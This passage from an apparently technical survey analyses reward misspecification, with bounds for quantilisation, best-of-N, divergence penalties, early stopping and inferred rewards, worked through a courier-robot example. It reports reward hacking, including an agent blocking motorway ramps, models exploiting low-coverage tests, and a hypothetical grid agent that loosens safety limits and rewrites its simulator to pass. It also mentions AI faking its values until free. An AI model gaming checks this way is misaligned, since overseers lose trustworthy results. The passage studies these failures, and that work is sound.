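The reward rises all the way down the table, while utility peaks at about q = 4.5% and then falls to zero. A designer who sees only R can't find the peak. To choose q well, the designer needs a reference policy to sample from and an upper limit on that policy's average hidden harm. Even then, the robot never does better than the couriers' own best deliveries.

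No other method with the same information gives a better guarantee. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's argument for this. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden harm averages k under the reference policy. An adversary could put all of the harm on the action whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor. The expected harm is then k times that factor, so the agent must limit the factor. Among all policies that increase no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the quantiliser earns the most reward, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

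The same post explains why subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the reward and then taking the best action does not help. The agent still chooses a single action, and that action might contain all the hidden harm.

These guarantees assume that the hidden part of the utility can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* also considers two other cases. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, limiting their average under the reference policy protects only an agent that imitates that policy exactly. If hidden losses can never exceed some amount c, as under a uniform bound, maximising the reward may be better, depending on c and k. The post concludes that experiments are needed to determine whether realistic and important tasks suit quantilisation.

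MIRI lists further weaknesses. The method depends heavily on the reference distribution, and it behaves poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The courier example shows how repetition can cause trouble. If harm adds up delivery by delivery, the quantiliser's error stays at 0.01 per delivery however long it works. But suppose the real harm comes only from ten throws in a row, which would make customers leave. The quantiliser throws ten times as often as the couriers, so a run of ten throws is 10¹⁰ times as likely. (It is still very unlikely, at 10⁻²⁰.)

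*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to tasks with many steps and an unknown penalty in the reward. This generalises quantilisation in repeated games where costs are independent. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, so in this sense quantilisation is no harder than ordinary optimisation.

### Best-of-N sampling

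Developers of language models often use best-of-N sampling, which is similar to quantilisation. A model produces N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it appears among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability in one sample. So C_π is at most N, and the average error is at most N × ε.

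If the robot considers N random courier deliveries and copies the one with the highest reward, it throws the parcel whenever any of them is a throw. Its average utility is therefore 0.999ᴺ × N/(N+1), which is 0.900 for N = 10, peaks at 0.939 for N = 31, and falls to 0.367 for N = 1,000. The designer can run the method without knowing about the errors, but can't choose N well without knowing about them. Each answer also takes N times as much work to produce.

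Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a regret bound for rewards between 0 and R_max:

regret ≤ e_max × (√C_R + √C_U) + 2R_max × √(½ ln(1 + (C_R − 1)/N)).

Here e_max is the largest error on any answer. C_R is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model produces an answer with the highest reward, and C_U is the same for the highest utility. The first term does not depend on N, while the second comes from taking too few samples and vanishes as N grows.

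For the robot, e_max is 1 and C_R is 1,000, so the first term is at least √1,000, or about 31.6, even though the robot can never lose more than 1. The bound depends on the largest error, so the small average error does not tighten it. The simpler limit of N × ε is more useful here as long as N is well below 1,000.

Aminian and colleagues also analyse a softer version, which picks each of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(bR), where the designer sets b. With b = 10 and unlimited samples, the robot throws about 1% of its parcels and averages 0.891. The softer version therefore does not collapse as N grows, but it loses some utility even where the reward is right.

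One experiment used a one-billion-parameter Olmo-2 language model to write answers and another language model to judge their true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when N was large, and soft selection reduced the decline. In theory, though, the ordinary version has the better regret bound if the reward has no error.

### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

Instead of capping the ratio of visit frequencies, a designer can charge the agent for it. The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

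χ² = the average under μ_ref of (μ_π/μ_ref − 1)².

It is zero when the two policies visit everything equally often. It also limits how much the average error can change. The average error under π minus the average error under the reference policy is

Σ μ_ref × (μ_π/μ_ref − 1) × e = Σ μ_ref × (μ_π/μ_ref − 1) × (e − ē),

where ē is the average error under the reference policy. Subtracting ē changes nothing because μ_π/μ_ref − 1 averages to zero under μ_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √χ² × σ_e, where σ_e is the error's standard deviation under the reference policy.

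For the couriers, σ_e is √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.0316. A robot that always throws has χ² = 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, so the bound on the increase in average error is √999 × 0.0316 = 0.999. The actual increase is also 0.999, from 0.001 to 1. For the quantiliser with q = 10%, χ² is 9 and the bound is √9 × 0.0316 = 0.095. The actual increase is only 0.009, and the limit based on the largest ratio is tighter in this case.

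A robot that maximises its average reward minus 0.0316 × √χ² is maximising a lower bound on its utility, apart from the constant ē. The best policy for this objective never chooses deliveries with a reward below about 0.85, and chooses the others more often the further their reward is above that threshold. It throws 1.3% of its parcels and its average U is 0.938, compared with the 0.861 guaranteed by the bound. The designer has to know σ_e, but not which deliveries have the wrong reward.

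*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places these penalties in one family, indexed by a number called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). Infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the best policy under that penalty is a quantiliser. The order matters most for the rare, extreme outputs that make a KL penalty fail when errors have heavy tails. The policy in the earlier example, which produces extreme outputs 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 0.16 but a χ² of about 100,000.

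### Rewards that correlate with the intended utility

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject a uniform error bound as a description of real rewards, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the reward differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They argue that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under some familiar kind of behaviour. They call R an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the intended utility U is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less utility than the reference policy. They use a chi-squared penalty to prevent this.

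Adding a constant to R or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, although either can make κ very large. In the courier example the correlation r is 0.994, but the robot that maximises R is reward hacking because its utility of 0 is below the couriers' 0.4995.

Their Theorem 5.1 follows from the inequality for χ². Measure U and R in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and call the results x and y. Then

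y = rx + √(1−r²) × z,

where z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and does not correlate with x. Now average everything under the new policy π. The average of z is at most √χ², so

average of x ≥ (1/r) × (average of y − √((1−r²)χ²)).

The left side is the improvement in utility over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Both U and R have a standard deviation of 0.289 under the couriers. For the robot that always throws, the theorem allows utility to fall by up to 1.734 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 1.729. For the quantiliser with q = 10%, the theorem guarantees an average utility of at least 0.857, and the actual average is 0.941.

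The theorem suggests maximising the average reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the reward's standard deviation times √(1−r²). Any policy for which the theorem's right-hand side is above zero is certainly better than the reference policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. If none does, the safe choice is to keep the reference policy.

The divergence has to compare occupancy measures. Chatbot training currently compares the probabilities of actions in each state, which makes no difference if an episode is a single reply. In longer tasks, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, one policy's doses were only slightly lower than the reference policy's in each state, but they took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with few exceptions, penalties on action probabilities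 alone cannot give a general guarantee.

They tested the idea in five settings, each with a flawed reward and a true one. In the traffic setting, for instance, the flawed reward was average speed, and an unrestrained agent raised it by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway, so cars on the ramps never got through. The chatbot setting used a small reward model as R and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

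| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

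The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all five settings. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11%. The flawed reward in that simulation left out the political cost of some decisions, and staying close to the reference policy ruled out most of the possible gain. Switching from KL to χ² also helped less consistently than switching from action probabilities to occupancy measures. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited scored best, at −10.24.

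These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know it would have to estimate r from cases whose true utility someone had judged.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same definition but looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all possible true rewards whose correlation with R is r under the reference policy.

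The worst case has an exact formula. With x and y as above, write x = ry + √(1−r²) × w, where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and does not correlate with y. Because y and w do not correlate, the squares of their averages under π add up to at most χ². The average of w is therefore at least −√(χ² − ȳ²), where ȳ is the average of y under π, and

average of x ≥ rȳ − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − ȳ²).

The robust policy maximises the right-hand side. This bound differs from the earlier one by the term ȳ², which removes the part of the divergence that the agent has used to raise its reward. For the robot that always throws, the bound gives a fall of 1.729 standard deviations, which is exact. For the 10% quantiliser, it guarantees 0.866 instead of 0.857.

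The guarantee depends strongly on r. If the designer can only be sure that r is 0.9, the 10% quantiliser's guaranteed utility falls from 0.866 to 0.582, and at r = 0.8 it falls to 0.415, below what the couriers achieve. A robust robot would then have to stay closer to the couriers, even though the reward is almost perfect on ordinary deliveries.

In experiments on the same five settings, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, since their method maximises worst-case return. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty strength. Liu and colleagues instead chose r by worst-case return, with values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

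Neither bound covers states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The true reward there could be arbitrarily bad, so a robust agent has to avoid them. Both methods estimate the ratio of visit frequencies with a second neural network, trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained this network too little, and its agents still reached some states and actions that the reference policy never visits. More thorough training reduced the problem. But in the pandemic and glucose settings the network flagged no such cases for any policy, and they suggest that it may have missed rare ones.

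A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This assumption rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy is vulnerable to. The variant did worse when the true reward depended on features it left out.

### Stopping before utility falls

Another way to keep an agent near its starting behaviour is to stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop. They represent policies as points and rewards as arrows, as in the triangle from the example of the terminal and instrumental goals. In larger problems the points form a solid with flat faces.

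Training on R moves the policy in R's direction. If the arrows for R and U are less than 90° apart, utility also rises at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't go further in that direction, so it turns and slides along the face. Each turn takes it further from R's direction, and eventually it may be moving against U.

The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two arrows. Suppose the next move makes an angle φ with the arrow for R. The move would lower some reward whose arrow is within θ of R's if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The gain in R per unit of distance is the length of R's arrow times cos φ, so the designer can stop once this gain falls below the arrow's length times sin θ.

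For the robot, suppose the couriers use 1,000 kinds of delivery equally often, and one of them is the throw. The cosine of θ is then the correlation, 0.994, so θ is about 6.3°. If training starts from the couriers' behaviour and always moves in the direction of steepest increase, the rule stops it after the robot has stopped using the lowest-scoring 77% of the kinds. The robot then throws 0.9% of its parcels and averages 0.916 in U. The rule guarantees only that utility has not fallen below the couriers' 0.4995.

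In their 2023 experiments, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated pairs of true and flawed rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. This loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but if θ is set too low, the agent may do as much damage as it would without the rule.

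The angle also weights every state and action equally, however rarely the reference policy visits it. Suppose the designer groups the ordinary deliveries into ten kinds, worth 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and lists the throw as an eleventh. The angle then grows from 6.3° to about 55°, even if the couriers still throw only one parcel in a thousand. If training starts with the robot choosing all eleven kinds equally often, the rule ends training after the robot has stopped choosing only the two worst ordinary kinds. A test on the couriers' deliveries is therefore not enough to set θ, because the designer also needs to know how wrong the reward is on actions the couriers rarely take.

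## Can a designer show that the error is bounded?

As the courier example showed, testing a reward on a sample of cases cannot establish a uniform bound, because it puts no limit on the error in untested cases. To cover those, the designer has to assume a limit on how fast the error can change. Suppose the error differs by at most Ld between any two cases a distance d apart. If every possible case lies within a distance r of a tested one, and no tested error is larger than m, then κ is at most m + Lr. This works when a case has few features. With ten levels per feature, a grid needs 100 tests for two features but 10 billion for ten. For text, L is also very large, because a small edit such as adding the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong.

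### Pass/fail graders

Suppose an answer is either correct or wrong and the grader either passes or fails it, so U and R are each 0 or 1. Every error is then −1, 0 or 1, so κ can be below 1 only if the grader never makes a mistake. If the grader errs in only one direction, adding a constant to the reward can halve κ to 0.5. The regret bound for a single answer, 2κ, is then 1, which is the largest regret possible.

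Grading mistakes can be common even in carefully made tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software projects and are graded by hidden tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents under human supervision confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review, with five software engineers per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any other broken tasks.

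If U is 1 for code that does what the prompt asks, the main faults correspond to errors in both directions:

| Fault | Typical effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | reject working code that differs in some unstated detail | −1 |
| Underspecified prompt | tests reject code for missing a requirement nobody stated | −1 |
| Misleading prompt | tests reject code that follows the prompt | −1 |
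| Low-coverage tests | accept incomplete code | +1 |

For a training reward, low-coverage tests are the most worrying of these, because a model can learn to exploit overestimates. They also seem hard to find automatically. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in only 4.1%.

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark, not a training reward, so the 30% figure does not measure the error in any model's training. A developer might remove bad tasks before training, or might use worse ones. But SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro before retracting that advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, separately estimates that 15% to 24% of the cases are unsolvable, some because the tests require exact class names that are not given in the task.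 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found that models which had seen that benchmark's problems in training were more likely to pass, because training had given them details that the tests required but the prompts left out.

Removing most of a pass/fail grader's faults lowers the average error, but κ stays at 1 until the last fault is gone. A designer using such a grader can therefore realistically hope to bound only the average error. The experiments with faulty graders showed that whether this is enough depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the remaining errors.

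### Attributes left out of the reward

A reward can also measure some things perfectly and ignore others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a company that ranks online content. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but it rewards only revenue and engagement because the other two are hard to measure. In the paper's simulation, overall utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

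Their general model describes the world by L attributes. Utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value b_i. The designer gives the robot a proxy that increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible, or keeps raising it without limit.

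Suppose a delivery company values speed x and care y in its robot, with U = x + y. The robot has limited time, so it must satisfy eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and each extra unit of speed or care takes more time than the one before. The best state is x = y = 0, where U = 0. The robot starts out slow and careful, at x = −1 and y = 0.49, where U = −0.51, and the company rewards it for speed alone.

As the robot speeds up, U rises to 0 and then falls, because the robot keeps giving up care until it reaches the lowest value possible. The result depends on how low that value is:

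| Lowest possible care | Final speed | Final U | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.23 | −0.07 | +0.44 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 | −3.80 |

The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which this must happen. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility at least u must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within the set. Then for any u, any proxy of the kind described and any attribute it leaves out, there is a threshold B such that utility ends up at u or lower if the omitted attribute can fall below B. If the set is not compact for some u, this conclusion fails, because for some incomplete proxy the robot can follow a path that keeps returning to states with utility at least u.

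In the proof, the set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. The robot can raise the score further by slightly lowering the ignored attribute and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new score is higher than that of any state worth at least u, so a robot that gets close enough to the maximum score must be in a state worth less than u. The proof works only if the ignored attribute can still go lower, which explains the threshold.

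The model also assumes that the robot can always trade away the ignored attribute. If careful handling were the fastest way to deliver parcels, rewarding speed would also protect care.

Such an omission rarely produces a small uniform error. In the example, R − U = −y, and care can range from −5 to about 0.69. Even after the designer adds the best constant, κ is 2.85, much larger than the 0.51 the company could have gained. If care could not fall below −0.3, κ would be about 0.5.

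Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how the designer can still gain, assuming that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. One way is for the robot to leave every ignored attribute unchanged. If the proxy equals U with those attributes fixed at their starting values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in U. But it is hard to make a robot avoid side effects on things nobody has listed. The robot may also have little room to improve anything. In the delivery example it could improve nothing, because it already uses all its time and extra speed would require less care.

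The designer can instead keep updating the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the rate at which it raises U divided by the rate at which it uses up resources. At the start of the example, the sensitivities are 1/e⁻¹ = 2.72 for speed and 1/e^0.49 = 0.61 for care, so trading care for speed raises U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes raises U for a while if the robot wastes no resources. The designer has to revise the proxy or stop the robot before the order of the sensitivities changes, which here happens at x = y = 0. This works only if the robot moves slowly compared with the designer's reactions and the designer can see all the attributes, including those missing from the proxy.

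Combining the two methods works even better. If each new proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. But if the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a lot of care for a tiny gain in speed.

### Rewards inferred from human choices

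A designer can infer a reward from people's choices instead of writing one by hand. This requires a model of how choices depend on utility. In a common one, Boltzmann rationality, a person who values one option Δ more than another, in suitable units, picks it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Solving for Δ gives Δ = ln(p/(1−p)).

Suppose people pick the better option one percentage point less often than the model predicts, perhaps because they sometimes press the wrong button. The designer then infers the wrong Δ:

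| Probability predicted by the model | Actual probability | True Δ | Inferred Δ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 98% | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 6.91 | 4.50 | 2.41 |

The same small mistake about behaviour causes an error in the inferred Δ that is 60 times as large in the last row as in the first. This is because a small change in p changes Δ by about 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, and this factor grows without limit as p approaches 1. If every probability stays between 10% and 90%, the factor is at most 11.1, so a one-percentage-point mistake causes an error of at most 0.11.

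Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show both results in a more general setting. Small, badly placed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but under certain conditions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. One condition is strong log-concavity, which means the fit to the data gets worse at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from its best value. In the two-option example, this rate is p(1−p), so the condition fails when choices are nearly certain.

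Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. They also point out that the analysis by Hong and colleagues assumes a single reward fits the data best, whereas in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. Finally, they object to measuring error by the plain distance between two rewards, because that distance can be large when the rewards lead to the same behaviour and small when they lead to opposite behaviour.

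### Distances that ignore harmless changes

STARC, the distance that Skalse and Abate use, ignores differences between rewards that do not affect how they rank policies. These differences come from potential-based shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. To remove them, STARC replaces each reward with the one of smallest Euclidean length among all rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, then divides that reward by its length. The STARC distance is half the distance between the two results. It is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the results point in opposite directions.

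For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, the first step gives:

| Action | U | Reduced U | R | Reduced R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0 | 0.166 | −0.05 | 0.137 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.315 | 0.05 | −0.260 |
| Hand over | 1 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 0.037 |
| Drop | 0.85 | 0.000 | 0.95 | 0.087 |

The reduced rewards have lengths of 0.387 and 0.309, and the angle between them is 22.5°, so their STARC distance is 0.195. The shaped reward that gave +9 for setting off and −9 for a delivery has a distance of 0 from U, although its κ is 10.

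A small STARC distance limits regret. Let u and r be the reduced rewards for U and R after scaling to length 1, and let D be the difference between the shares of time that the best policy for U and the agent's policy spend on each transition. The agent's policy is best for r, so r·D ≤ 0, and therefore

u·D ≤ (u − r)·D ≤ |u − r| × |D| ≤ 2d × √2,

where d is the STARC distance. Multiplying by the length ℓ of the reduced U and by the effective horizon shows that the regret is at most 2√2 × dℓ/(1−γ). For the robot this is 2.1, about the same as the earlier bound of 2, and the actual regret is 0.71. The advantage of the new bound is that adding shaping or a constant to R cannot make it worse.

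EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes shaping from the two rewards and then calculates the distance between them as √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a chosen distribution of transitions. This does not require the environment's transition probabilities, but the result depends on the chosen distribution. In the courier example, the reward's correlation with U on the couriers' own deliveries was 0.994, so the EPIC distance on those deliveries is only 0.05, but a robot that maximises the reward throws every parcel over the fence.

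Neither distance lets a designer certify a reward without knowing U. The distances are more useful for finding problems. If two reward models trained on different groups of raters are 0.4 apart in STARC distance, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more away from U, because their distances to U add up to at least 0.4.

Skalse and Abate use STARC to study how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. For Boltzmann rationality, they show that the inferred reward is always within a distance ε of the true reward if and only if people act exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their true one. A wrong guess about how noisy people's choices are meets this condition, because more noise affects choices in the same way as scaling down the reward. Scaling doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, so the ranking stays right however wrong the guess is.

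A designer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor cannot guarantee that the error is small. Suppose a courier has a discount factor of 0.9 and the designer assumes 0.95. The courier could have either of two utilities: one adds 90 to U for driving and subtracts 100 for either way of delivering, and the other does the reverse. At γ = 0.9 both changes are pure shaping, so the courier behaves the same way under both utilities and the designer infers the same reward. But at γ = 0.95, driving and handing over is worth −41.5 under the first utility and +61.0 under the second, while waiting is worth 0 under both, so the inferred reward cannot be close to both utilities. With larger additions, the STARC distance between the two utilities approaches 1, which puts the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. The same problem arises if the designer is slightly wrong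 about the dynamics.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred preference. A person who barely prefers handing over to dropping hands over slightly more than half the time, and someone with the opposite preference does so slightly less than half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, no limit on the change in behaviour guarantees a STARC distance below 1.

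These results describe the worst case, and STARC makes some of them look worse than they are. If a person really is almost indifferent, getting the preference backwards does very little harm. It does more harm if their choices look random for another reason, such as inattention. The two courier utilities are also odd, with scores near 100 that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but the designer would have to be sure that the true reward isn't one of them.

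### Is there a single intended utility?

All of this assumes that U exists, and behaviour alone cannot determine what it is. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that looking for the simplest joint explanation of a person's behaviour cannot reveal both the person's reward and how the person acts on it. For example, a courier who always hands over parcels might want to hand them over and be good at it, or might want not to and always choose the worst action for that goal.

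*Expectation Alignment* disputes that a true human reward function exists and starts instead from what a person expects the agent to do. People choose a reward because they believe it will lead to certain behaviour, and the reward is misspecified if the agent does not meet those expectations. A designer can check an expectation such as "the robot never enters the garden" without assigning a number to every state and action.

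*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* raises a different difficulty. When a contract doesn't cover an event, courts and social norms help fill the gap, so what the parties owe each other may depend on a judgement made afterwards. Similarly, if a designer has never thought about drones, there may be no fact yet about how much a drone delivery is worth, in which case R − U has no definite value for that delivery.

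The mathematics still works if we replace U with a set of acceptable utilities. Suppose that any two of them differ by at most D at every state and action, and that R is within κ of one of them. Then R is within κ + D of all of them, and the regret under each is at most 2(κ + D)/(1−γ), so disagreement loosens the bound just as error does. For example, if two managers differ by 0.3 on the value of leaving a parcel with a neighbour, every reward must differ from at least one manager's value by at least 0.15.

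Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from such disagreement. People's values differ even after long reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went, so human values form a region rather than a point. A future shaped by an AI whose values fall inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person's values. On this view, the designer has to get the AI's values close enough to human values, but nobody knows how close that is.

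### Is a slightly wrong objective catastrophic?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's influential essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving a single human value out of an AI could make the future almost worthless, even if the AI had almost all the others. He imagines a mind that lacks boredom and spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or friendship but doesn't care whether the discovery or friendship is real. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this damaging, but not that every omission would.

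Grace replies that these examples set a whole component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about the effects of small changes to it. She points out that a drawing of a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces rarely leave out the nose. She expects a system that learns values from many examples to make small errors too, and expects those errors to shrink with more data.

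The delivery example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the company rewards x + wy, where y is care, w is its weight, and y cannot fall below −5. The reward is correct when w = 1.

| Weight on care, w | Care the robot chooses | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.005 | −0.00003 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | −1.70 | −1.11 |
| 0.01 | −3.92 | −3.24 |
| 0 | −5 | −4.31 |

With a weight of 0.99, κ is at most 0.03 after adding the best constant, and the robot behaves almost perfectly. Leaving care out of the formula is a short edit, but it makes κ a hundred times larger. Grace and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right about their own examples, and which example is relevant depends on the kind of error training produces.

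Grace's evidence from faces mainly supports a small average error. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent that maximises a reward looks for whatever scores highest, including cases unlike anything in its training data. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its real ones, which could be arbitrarily far from those it was trained on. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for catastrophe avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough.

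Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how misaligned an AI would have to be before it was willing to disempower humanity. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but not dangerously so. Thorstad describes two more serious possibilities. One is catastrophic underweighting, where the agent cares far too little about human disempowerment, like the robot with a weight of 0.01 on care. The other is rapid swamping, where the agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

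A small error can cause swamping if it grows with quantity. Suppose disempowering humanity lowers utility by one billion, and an agent overvalues each cup of tea by 0.001. The error on a trillion extra cups would then offset that loss. A small bound on the error in the value of the whole outcome would rule this out, but a bound on the error per cup does not.

Thorstad thinks that neither possibility has good support. He argues that the known examples of agents learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand human values well enough not to take a badly stated goal literally. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise the objection to giving people tumours, but it is weak evidence about what a system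 would do if training strongly rewarded it for finding cures.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent needs an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, with the designer's true reward between −1 and 1. An agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises a proxy. Theorem 1 says that if the expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold V†, the proxy must contain at least

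(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number v is roughly what an agent can expect to earn, in true reward, by maximising a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. The last factor is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V† and v.

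The factor 1/p appears because a safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes above unsafe ones for the agent to find one it can reach. Random behaviour is safe in this setting, since only a capable agent can bring about the extreme outcomes that a faulty proxy scores highly. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes.

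With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the KL factor is 2.33 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot for a person to write, but a large dataset can contain it. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description would be. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes about 6.6 bits. Terabytes are necessary only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of several trillion is safe.

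The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Grace's argument, by contrast, depends on a system being able to generalise from examples. Marklund and colleagues partly address this by grouping outcomes into clusters with the same reward. The factor p then becomes the chance of reaching a given cluster. If the agent could reach some cluster half the time, the bound in the example would fall below 5 bits. They argue that clusters may be as hard to reach as single outcomes, but they assume a deterministic environment in which either all the outcomes in a cluster are reachable or none are.

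The paper's Theorem 3 shows that even a small amount of information can help a less capable agent. If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy and a strong enough KL penalty with which the agent does better than any policy chosen without information. The theorem does not specify which proxy the designer should use or how strong the penalty should be.

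## What does the bound guarantee when several agents share one intended utility?

Suppose a company runs a fleet of robots that share one intended utility U. Each robot i maximises its own reward R_i = U + e_i, with a uniform bound κ on the size of the errors. A single agent with such a reward loses at most 2κ/(1−γ). In a fleet, the same amount limits the harm when one robot changes its policy to increase its own reward. It does not limit the loss when every robot follows its own reward, and the fleet can then lose nearly everything it could have achieved.

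### Games, equilibria and potentials

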